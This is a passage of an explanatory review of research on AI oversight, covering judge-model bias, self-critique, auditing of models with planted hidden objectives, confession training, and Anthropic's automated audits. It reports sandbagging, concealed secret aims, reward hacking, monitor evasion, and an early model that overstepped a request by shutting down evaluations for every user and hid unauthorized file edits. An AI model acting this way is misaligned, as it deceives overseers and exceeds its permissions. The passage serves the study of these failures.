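Much of the early work concerned models grading their own output. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tended to score their own text above other models' text, even when people thought the two equally good. Several public leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking for this reason, but that is enough only if the other models don't share the judge's mistakes.

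### How alike two models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether they do, and first needed a measure of similarity. Raw agreement is a poor one, because accurate models agree a lot anyway. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on about 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

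κ = (*A* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and *E* is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two. "Independent" here means that each model gets a random selection of questions right and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

Take 100 questions with four options each, and two models that each get 70 right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49 questions and both wrong on 9. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of those 9, so *E* is 52%. Suppose the actual results are these:

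| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Only the first model right | 10 |
| Only the second model right | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 16 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 4 |

The models give the same answer on 76 questions, so

κ = (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5

The score is 0 for two independent models, 1 for two that always give the same answer, and negative for two that agree less often than independent models would.

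The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, also accounts for each model's confidence. One model might put 51% on the first option and 49% on the second, while another does the reverse. Their predictions are nearly identical, but a count of final answers would record a disagreement. CAPA instead uses the chance that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

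### Why similar models get higher marks

Suppose the second model in the example grades the first, and accepts an answer whenever it matches its own. It gives the first model a score of 76%, although the true figure is 70%, because it accepts 16 of the 30 wrong answers and rejects 10 of the 70 right ones. An independent model that was also right 70% of the time would score only 52% with this judge. Shared mistakes alone can therefore make a judge favour models like itself, even if it doesn't recognise their work or prefer their style. This is the same covariance as in Ghanem's builder and checker.

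Goel and colleagues tested for the effect with nine judges and 39 models. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects, keeping only those that make sense without answer options. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

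One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84.

Part of that correlation is innocent. Better models deserve higher scores, and they may also resemble a good judge more. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure the link that remains once accuracy is held constant:

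| Judge (size in billions of parameters) | Partial correlation of score with similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.60 |
| Ministral (8) | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 0.35 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the remaining variation in scores that goes with similarity, about 12% to 42%. The larger judges are less affected, and all nine judges date from 2024, so the figures for current models may be lower. The control for accuracy is imperfect, because it uses a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for its accuracy in free text. The correlations also don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues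 describe as an open problem.

Similarity also mattered when larger models were trained on labels from smaller ones. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two had been least alike.

### Shared mistakes across companies

Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models from a public leaderboard, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

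In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. The actual rate was 60%. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with the 13% expected from random errors.

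Using a judge from a different company is a weak safeguard against shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. On the smaller of two leaderboards, coming from the same company was associated with only about 2 percentage points more agreement on errors, a smaller increase than the one associated with a modest rise in one model's accuracy. On the larger leaderboard, the increase for models from the same company was about 7 points, and sharing an architecture also had a stronger association with agreement than on the smaller one.

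Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge. Each judge overrated weaker models, especially those related to it, and underrated stronger ones. It underrated stronger models because, as in the first example, a judge that grades by its own answers rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. An older model may therefore overrate or underrate a newer one.

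Mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of the trend with accuracy. Suppose a key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two good models both give the true answer to those questions. They will appear to have made the same mistakes. These questions make up 20% of a model's apparent errors if it is marked wrong on 10% of all questions, but only 4% if it is marked wrong on half. I would not expect this to explain agreement of 60%, but it would make good models look more alike than they are.

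### Finding faults and repairing them

A model can correct itself only if it notices that something is wrong. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries and found that the critiques helped people spot flaws. A year later, Huang and colleagues argued that the models of the time could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help, and that reconsidering sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

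Recent models are much better at repairing faults that somebody has planted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash spoil each one in four ways. For example, it might change "install only if the user is an administrator" to the reverse. They then asked models to improve the spoiled answers, with or without feedback on what was wrong:

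| Share of faults repaired | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted faults | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted faults | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, faults raised by real users | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, faults raised by real users | 26% | 53% |

The top left figure is a good result for unaided self-critique, but Gemini 3 Flash had planted the faults itself, so they were of kinds it could come up with. A checker can miss far more of the mistakes that arise naturally, as the example with easy and hard jobs showed, and the lower figures for real users' complaints fit that pattern. Those lower figures are rough because a judge model decided whether each fault was gone, and people agreed with it only weakly on the real faults, though they largely agreed with it on the planted ones.

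Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether a model is worse at judging answers with the kinds of faults it is worse at repairing. To get pairs of answers in which the better one was known, they used cases where Qwen3-8B had repaired a planted fault with feedback but failed without it. Gemini 3 Flash compared the two versions. It chose the repaired version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the same fault unaided, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback, so its failure rate more than doubled.

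A stronger judge did not remove the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the faulty and repaired versions in 205 cases where Gemini 3 Flash had repaired a planted fault only after feedback. It preferred the repaired version in 54.6% of cases, and in the rest it called a tie or chose the faulty version. These results could occur even if models do not protect their own work, because some faults may be hard for any model to see, like Eckhardt and Lee's difficult inputs.

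One might try to select models whose two roles at least agree. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers its own question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and is later asked whether the example is valid. Models with similar scores on the original questions differed widely in how often they agreed with themselves.

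Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these results with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their general accuracy. Ten models are too few to settle whether consistency is harmful, but the finding doesn't support choosing a model because it judges its own answers to be correct.

### What a checker has to be shown

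The best argument for self-critique is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In the eight queens puzzle, a player must place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two attack each other. Finding an arrangement takes some work, but anyone can check one by looking along the rows, columns and diagonals. A model that often fails to solve such a puzzle may still be able to write a correct check for it.

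*CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) describes a system built on this principle for scheduling and similar problems. Some copies of a model translate the written problem into constraints for a solver. Other copies write checking programs from the problem description alone, so a mistake in a proposed solution can't influence the checks. These programs run as ordinary code, and if most of them reject a solution, the model that produced it may repair it or decide that the checks are wrong. On 100 problems, the system did better than earlier methods with all five models tested. The checks would still miss an error if every copy misread the problem in the same way.

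A checker also needs the material that the answer was supposed to be consistent with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not estimate the cost from them. A judge given only this reply, which sounds properly cautious, found no error in three attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price per square foot.

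A better judge did not make up for missing source material. Kumar and colleagues used three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. On one set of claims, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 50%. Without the source, the three judges scored between 57% and 59%. With it, they scored between 78% and 80%. In another test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found nearly as many errors as they did with all of it.

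Acting on an uninformed judge's advice can do damage. In an instruction-following test, a model's answers at first satisfied 84% of the constraints they were meant to meet. Kumar and colleagues then had the model revise them under different conditions:

| What the model received | Constraints satisfied after revision |
|---|---|
| Criticism from a judge that had not seen the task | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
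| A correct list of the constraints it had broken | 90% |

Reconsidering alone improved the model's answers slightly, but following bad advice worsened them by much more, and further rounds of that advice made them worse still. A judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much harm as one in the extreme condition, where the whole task was hidden. Kumar and colleagues made numerical predictions before running the experiments, and most of those predictions failed, so the measurements are better supported than the theory that prompted them.

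At the other extreme, a judge may have the answer key. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three judges the reference answers to some mathematics problems and mixed in 100 control answers whose correctness a program had already established. All three judges marked every control correctly. They only had to recognise that two expressions were equivalent, which is much easier than marking from their own knowledge. Yang and Hou still caution that judges with similar training can agree on the disputed cases without being right.

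### Judging research proposals

Many decisions have no answer key to give a judge model. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. This matters because developers hope to hand more of that research to models, and someone will have to choose which work is worth doing.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first they agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and had scored at least two points apart. They estimate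 that other experienced researchers would match the resulting labels 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the right answer on 60% of pairs. With so few pairs, random guessing would score anywhere from about 40% to 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, and every other model fell within that range. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting.

Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric in their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

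The labels are expert opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them, as a model stronger than its judge does. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers had too little time, about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models had too little information because they could not search the web. The schedule in the paper supports the ten-minute estimate. More time might raise the human figure, the models' figure or both.

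Models do far better when they can check their guesses against experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to plan the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computing time, although the uncertainty is large. A poor guess does little harm in that setting because the next result reveals it, but a model that misjudges the value of a safety proposal gets no such correction.

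### Mistakes and motives

Nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments came from missing knowledge, a slip in reasoning or a planted fault. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had usually failed to notice the error. No judge had anything to gain by staying silent, so the miss rates don't measure how often a model would notice a fault and not report it. The assistant that aims to please could judge MMLU-Pro answers well, just as it would do well on an ordinary quiz.

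TASTE comes closest to testing a model's standard as well as its knowledge. The models were given the researchers' rubric and still rewarded proposals for answering the question. This could be a habit left over from training them to follow instructions, or they may have been unable to tell what else made a proposal good, and the scores would look the same either way.

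## Experiments with models given bad objectives on purpose

The judge models in the last section missed many errors, but none had an incentive to hide them. To estimate the admission rate used in the Bayesian calculation, researchers train a known fault into a language model. They then question the model about itself, or give it to an auditor who doesn't know the fault, and count the admissions and misses.

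### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. This can change the model's behavior more broadly than they intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers on topics unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

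Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such models can accurately report how training has changed them. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to undo the damage by training the same models on correct answers or secure code, which they call realignment.

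To measure behaviour, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for insults or for advice on committing a crime. They collected ten answers to each prompt and counted only the one that a judge model scored as most harmful. They also asked the models to assess themselves, without showing them their earlier answers. A model had to choose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", rate itself with a number, or say how well a statement described it. In a fourth, indirect method, the prompt said that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers recorded which language the model used. In a separate test of intentions, the models chose between good and bad actions in imaginary situations.

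All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. These are averages over the three sizes:

| Models | Harmful behaviour | Stated intentions | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Trivia models after realignment | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Code models after realignment | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

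The self-assessments correlated with behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 15 models. Nobody had taught these models to describe themselves as harmful, so this is good evidence that a self-check can reveal a fault in a model's values.

A clean self-report is weaker evidence that the fault has gone. When Vaugrante and colleagues realigned the smallest trivia model, its self-assessed harmfulness fell from 0.65 to 0.14, but its actual harmfulness score fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. Someone who relied on the self-assessment would have concluded that realignment had largely worked. Realignment did work in the largest trivia model, where both scores fell close to their original levels.

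The trivia results may also have a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer for an assistant. Once it has learned to answer correctly again, it would go back to calling itself harmless, whatever its behaviour. This would explain the smallest model's scores, but not why the code models' self-assessments rose, since those models had learned to write insecure code, not to give false answers.

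### Harmful models that describe themselves as good

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a much larger difference between how models describe themselves and how they behave in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad data. They then showed each version descriptions of two AI systems, one well behaved and one harmful, and asked which it resembled more.

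| Fine-tuned on | Prompts with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Description the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | The harmful system, in 96–100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | The well-behaved system, every time |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | The well-behaved system, every time |
| Bad security advice | 97% | The well-behaved system, every time |

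By this measure the security model was the most harmful of the six, and it never once picked the harmful description.

In another test, the models saw one of their own answers next to an answer of the opposite kind and chose which they would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the code model was consistently choosing the harmless answer, even when its own answer was the harmful one. Weckauff and colleagues found the same pattern, though weaker, in a second model, Llama 3.1 70B.

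Three of the six faults therefore produced an admission. This fraction can't be used to estimate how many systems with bad values would admit to them, because researchers chose the six datasets rather than sampling from faults that arise in practice. Nobody knows whether those faults resemble the financial model or the security model.

The models' self-reports also depend on how the question is asked. The three models that chose the well-behaved description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 when asked for a rating directly, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning. An auditor who had the earlier rating would have noticed that something had changed.

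Weckauff and colleagues suggest that even accurate self-reports may not come from introspection. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice may instead teach a model to play a malicious character, and such a character would call itself malicious. Their preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment correspond to nearly perpendicular directions, so training could shift one without shifting the other.

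### Teaching a model to own up

Developers can also try to raise the admission rate. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did so by training GPT-4.1 to answer each of 385 school-level questions once correctly and once falsely, and then to reply honestly when the user asked whether the answer had been true.

The model was tested with and without the extra training on long tasks in which its instructions included a secret aim and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to arrange travel for a conference and secretly book only American Airlines flights, although these were far more expensive. Without the training, it always denied having a secret aim. With the training, it admitted nearly every secret aim and falsely admitted to having one at most 1% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret aims admitted with the share of admissions that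 were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. The training changed the model's reporting but not its success at pursuing the secret aims.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently and confidently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained it to give the correct verdict on its answers, which contradicted what it believed. Much of the benefit returned when they trained it to give the false verdict it believed. The method seems to make a model report what it believes, so an assistant that thinks a reassuring answer about a retirement plan was good would not confess to a fault in it.

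The secret aims were also written in the model's instructions, where it could read them. A model that learned an objective in training may be unable to describe it, and Li and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to that case.

### A separate reward for confessing

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind a related method that OpenAI researchers published in late 2025. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have achieved and states whether its answer did so. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it gained by cheating and earn more by reporting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which people can turn themselves in.

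The judge of the confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues expect models to learn to confess honestly instead, because that is easier. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one receives more reward on average as long as the judge can confirm it more than half the time. Confirming one specific admission is usually easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

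One test used requests that fixed the number of words in each sentence. The same weak model, which was bad at counting, judged both the answers and the confessions. The model in training learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of some other length, and the judge often accepted it. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly 100% of these failures.

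This result is especially useful because nobody planted the fault. The model learned to cheat during ordinary reward-driven training and still reported the cheating. However, the user's request contained the complete, correct standard, and checking whether the model had met it required only counting. A confession about whether advice was good for the user would need a standard that isn't in the request. The model itself lists what a good answer should achieve, so an assistant that aims to please could list "reassure the user" and truthfully report success.

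Barak and colleagues found that a model is more likely to leave a failure out of its confession if it was confused than if it broke the rule deliberately. Training generally made models more likely to say plainly that their bad behaviour had caused a failure. The exception was a test in which models gave wrong answers on purpose because a high score would have stopped their developers from releasing them. Most of the incomplete confessions in that test admitted that the answers were wrong but left out the motive, which is what matters in an audit of values. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly about everything its developers ask and still not mention a problem they never thought to ask about.

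### Admission rates that change between training runs

Even a carefully measured admission rate may not apply to the next version of a model. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 runs of one training procedure on a small model. The task was to combine four numbers in a sum to reach a target. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, but the training that followed rewarded only correct solutions.

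The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the task, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but they admitted their failures between 26% and 90% of the time. Splitting the calculations into different-sized batches should make no difference in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors alone were enough to spread the admission rate from 19% to 85%. Larger models also varied widely in how often they admitted failure, although their ability at the task varied more too.

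Admitting an arithmetical failure is much simpler than admitting bad values, but the spread in admission rates would matter if it carried over to values. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 systems were good and 1% of the good ones raised false alarms. A system with a clean report would then have a 92.3% chance of having good values at the lowest admission rate and a 98.9% chance at the highest, even though the developers had followed the same procedure in both cases.

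Feng and colleagues attribute the variation to behaviour that the reward leaves unspecified. They taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to say it, and after further training the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% between runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. Confession training rewards admissions, so the rate of admissions may vary less between runs. Feng and colleagues also reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour after a failure, though their smallest models then solved fewer problems.

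### Auditors looking for a hidden objective

Auditors can look for a hidden objective without relying on what the model admits. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Its real objective was a high score, even if that meant doing things people didn't want. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective.

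One technique from that work is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned what to keep quiet about as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else. What auditors find also depends on their access to the model. In another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, people who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

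Direct questions would have revealed very little about the model with the hidden objective. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a copy of it 100 general questions about its behaviour. Other researchers had built the copy from an openly available model. It had 52 separate habits that served its objective, and its answers revealed only two of them.

Teams of people are expensive, and nobody can repeat a game once the players know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with planted faults and had an AI agent audit them. Each model has one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind those of late 2026. It talked to the target, used whatever tools the researchers had given it, and named ten possible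 faults. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text outside any conversation. The results depended heavily on the fault:

- A model that withheld information to protect animals gave itself away in ordinary conversation, and the auditor identified this fault in 60 of 64 attempts.
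- A model that deferred to users even when they were wrong is much closer to the pleasing assistant. Conversation alone exposed it in only 17 of 64 attempts. When the auditor could also read transcripts from Petri, a program that tests models in longer conversations, it succeeded in 41.
- Some models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this until a tool had the models write users' messages. They produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which suggested what to test.

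The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model. Averaged across all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest.

Sometimes the auditor had the evidence and misread it. One planted fault made a model increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries of its test conversations described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. Another tool altered the targets' internal activity to make them more honest. The targets then confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads, which lowered its success rate to 22.3%.

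These percentages don't quite give the rates that the Bayesian calculation needs, which are how often the auditor would have passed a faulty model and how often it would have accused a sound one. Every target had a planted fault. The auditor worked from that premise and always had to name ten candidates, so it could never return a clean report.

Shenoy and colleagues combined auditing with self-report. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained one small add-on, the introspection adapter, that makes any of the copies describe what it has learned. When attached to models not used in its training, the adapter raised the AuditBench agent's success rate to 59%. With the adapter, the model that exploited its reward model reported 16 of its 52 habits instead of two, but it never stated the objective that connected them.

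The adapter also raises false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two of the models that Taylor and colleagues had trained to underperform on purpose. It reported this kind of fault in 33.0% of its answers about them, but also in 15.8% of its answers about models with other faults. If we already thought a model had a 10% chance of having this kind of fault, one such answer would raise that to about 19%, which is only enough to justify a closer look.

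### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Auditors sometimes inspect a model's training data instead of the model. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can miss a trait that one model passes to another. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes the experiment, a "teacher" model with some trait writes sequences of numbers, the researchers filter them, and a "student" model trains on what remains. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the researchers then ask the student a question such as "What's your favorite color?" and check whether the teacher's answer has become more likely. Often it has, and Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also found it when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

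A person or a judge model that read the numbers would find nothing in them about colours. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers removes the effect, so the trait seems to pass through the teacher's exact choices and not through any meaning. This could make a judge model unreliable, because developers often train one model on another's output. A judge trained on text from the model it will later assess might acquire that model's fault, even if someone had screened the text.

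Researchers disagree about whether a judge from another lineage would be safe. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, because otherwise the same numbers would not correspond to the same internal quirks. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with a test on two unrelated models. A Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after learning from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats.

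*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Some of these pairs differed in their starting weights, their training data or both, so a separate lineage doesn't rule out transfer.

It is also unclear whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a model's weights, and that it depended on using similar prompts in training and testing. The traits were also mostly simple preferences, such as a favourite animal. Developers have reason to record which model's output a checker was trained on, but these experiments don't show how often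 a misaligned objective would spread this way.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning a model that has already learned what people expect of an assistant. The fine-tuning changes the model's behavior but probably leaves its knowledge of the right standard intact, so the model can detect the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models readily confessed until further training taught them not to. They also cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning alters only a small, easily interpreted part of a model, which would make planted faults easier to find.

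A fault that arises during a model's main training may be different. If developers reward an assistant for pleasing users throughout training, the same rewards shape both its behaviour and its standard for a good answer. The assistant has no earlier standard by which its flattery would look unusual.

Shenoy and colleagues came close to testing this. They normally trained the introspection adapter on a sound model and then applied it to faulty versions. For two of the AuditBench faults, they instead started from a model that already had the fault, which made the fault part of the adapter's baseline. The share of answers in which the adapter named the fault fell from 22% to 8% in one case and from 26% to 10% in the other. Without the adapter, neither model had ever reported its fault, so some trace of the fault was still available to the adapter. The experiment covered only two faults, and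 both were planted.

Natural faults may be easier to find than planted ones in some respects. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of criticism of flatterers, so an assistant that aims to please may well have learned what honest advice looks like. Researchers also trained many of the planted models to deny their faults, which ordinary training does not set out to do. The model that wrote false word counts had developed its fault naturally, and it reported the fault almost every time.

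That model knew what the user had asked for, but an assistant that believes a worried user needs reassurance is sincerely mistaken about its purpose. In their work on confession training, Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to leave out a failure when they were genuinely confused, as this assistant would be.

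## Audits in which a developer's models assess their own family

Researchers who plant faults in a model can count how many an auditor misses. A developer auditing a new model before release can't do this, because nobody knows which faults the model has. Models do much of this auditing, and they often belong to the same family as the model under test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the practice in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its new models.

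### How an automated audit runs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains the main procedure, which the company calls an automated behavioural audit:

1. Staff prepare about 1,150 scenario descriptions and write most of them by hand. They cover attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave, and routine use.
2. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It can play the user, invent the results of the model's actions, or give the model an isolated computer to work on. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else.
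3. A judge model reads the transcripts and scores the tested model on several dozen measures, such as flattering or deceiving users.
4. Staff read some of the transcripts.

Each model goes through about 2,300 sessions, and one session can include dozens of conversations. Over the whole assessment of Mythos Preview, including many other tests, staff read "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts. The targeted tests alone produced tens or hundreds of thousands, so people did not read most of the transcripts.

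It also matters which transcripts people read. In one check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that it scored above a set threshold. Only one showed behaviour related to sandbagging. In that transcript, Mythos Preview found the hidden answers to a prediction task, used them to build a nearly perfect solution, and then submitted a less accurate one that would look less suspicious.

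The researcher could see that most of the alarms were false, but not how many cases the grader had missed, because those would be among the other 980 or so transcripts. Even if someone had read 100 of these at random and found nothing, the rest could still have contained about 30 cases.

Anthropic knows of some problems that its audits missed. Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, the company spent 24 hours running about a dozen quick assessments, including a larger automated audit. They produced no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, so Anthropic went ahead. Early versions of the model then caused a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user. In another, it found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the project's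 change history.

Anthropic explains that the investigator is poor at simulating very long working sessions and that the worst behaviours are rare. An audit can therefore miss a fault even if the judge's standard is right, because the faulty behaviour never appears in a transcript. The company later concluded that these versions were taking reckless shortcuts on their assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. If so, the 24-hour review was right about the model's goals but gave little warning of how it would behave.

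### Claude Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic says staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests that measure it, and warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

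Anthropic judged the risk small because it thinks that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Only the second reason depends on the tests, and it is weaker because some of the evidence may have come from software that the model had helped to repair. The scoring error that Chen found in a customer-service benchmark shows that an honest mistake in such software can matter as much as sabotage.

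Finding no evidence of bad goals means more if the model could not have hidden them. According to a review by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic claims in a separate report on sabotage risk that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" from such an assessment. In the Bayesian calculation, this means that bad systems would rarely receive a clean report.

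Anthropic tested a related ability in Mythos Preview by telling it to complete a harmful side task during other work without alerting a monitor based on Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. These low rates are some evidence that the model is bad at concealment. But hiding an objective may be easier than hiding a side task, and a model could fail the test on purpose to seem harmless. Anthropic therefore claims only moderate confidence that Mythos Preview could not have hidden an objective throughout the assessment.

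### Mythos Preview as its own judge

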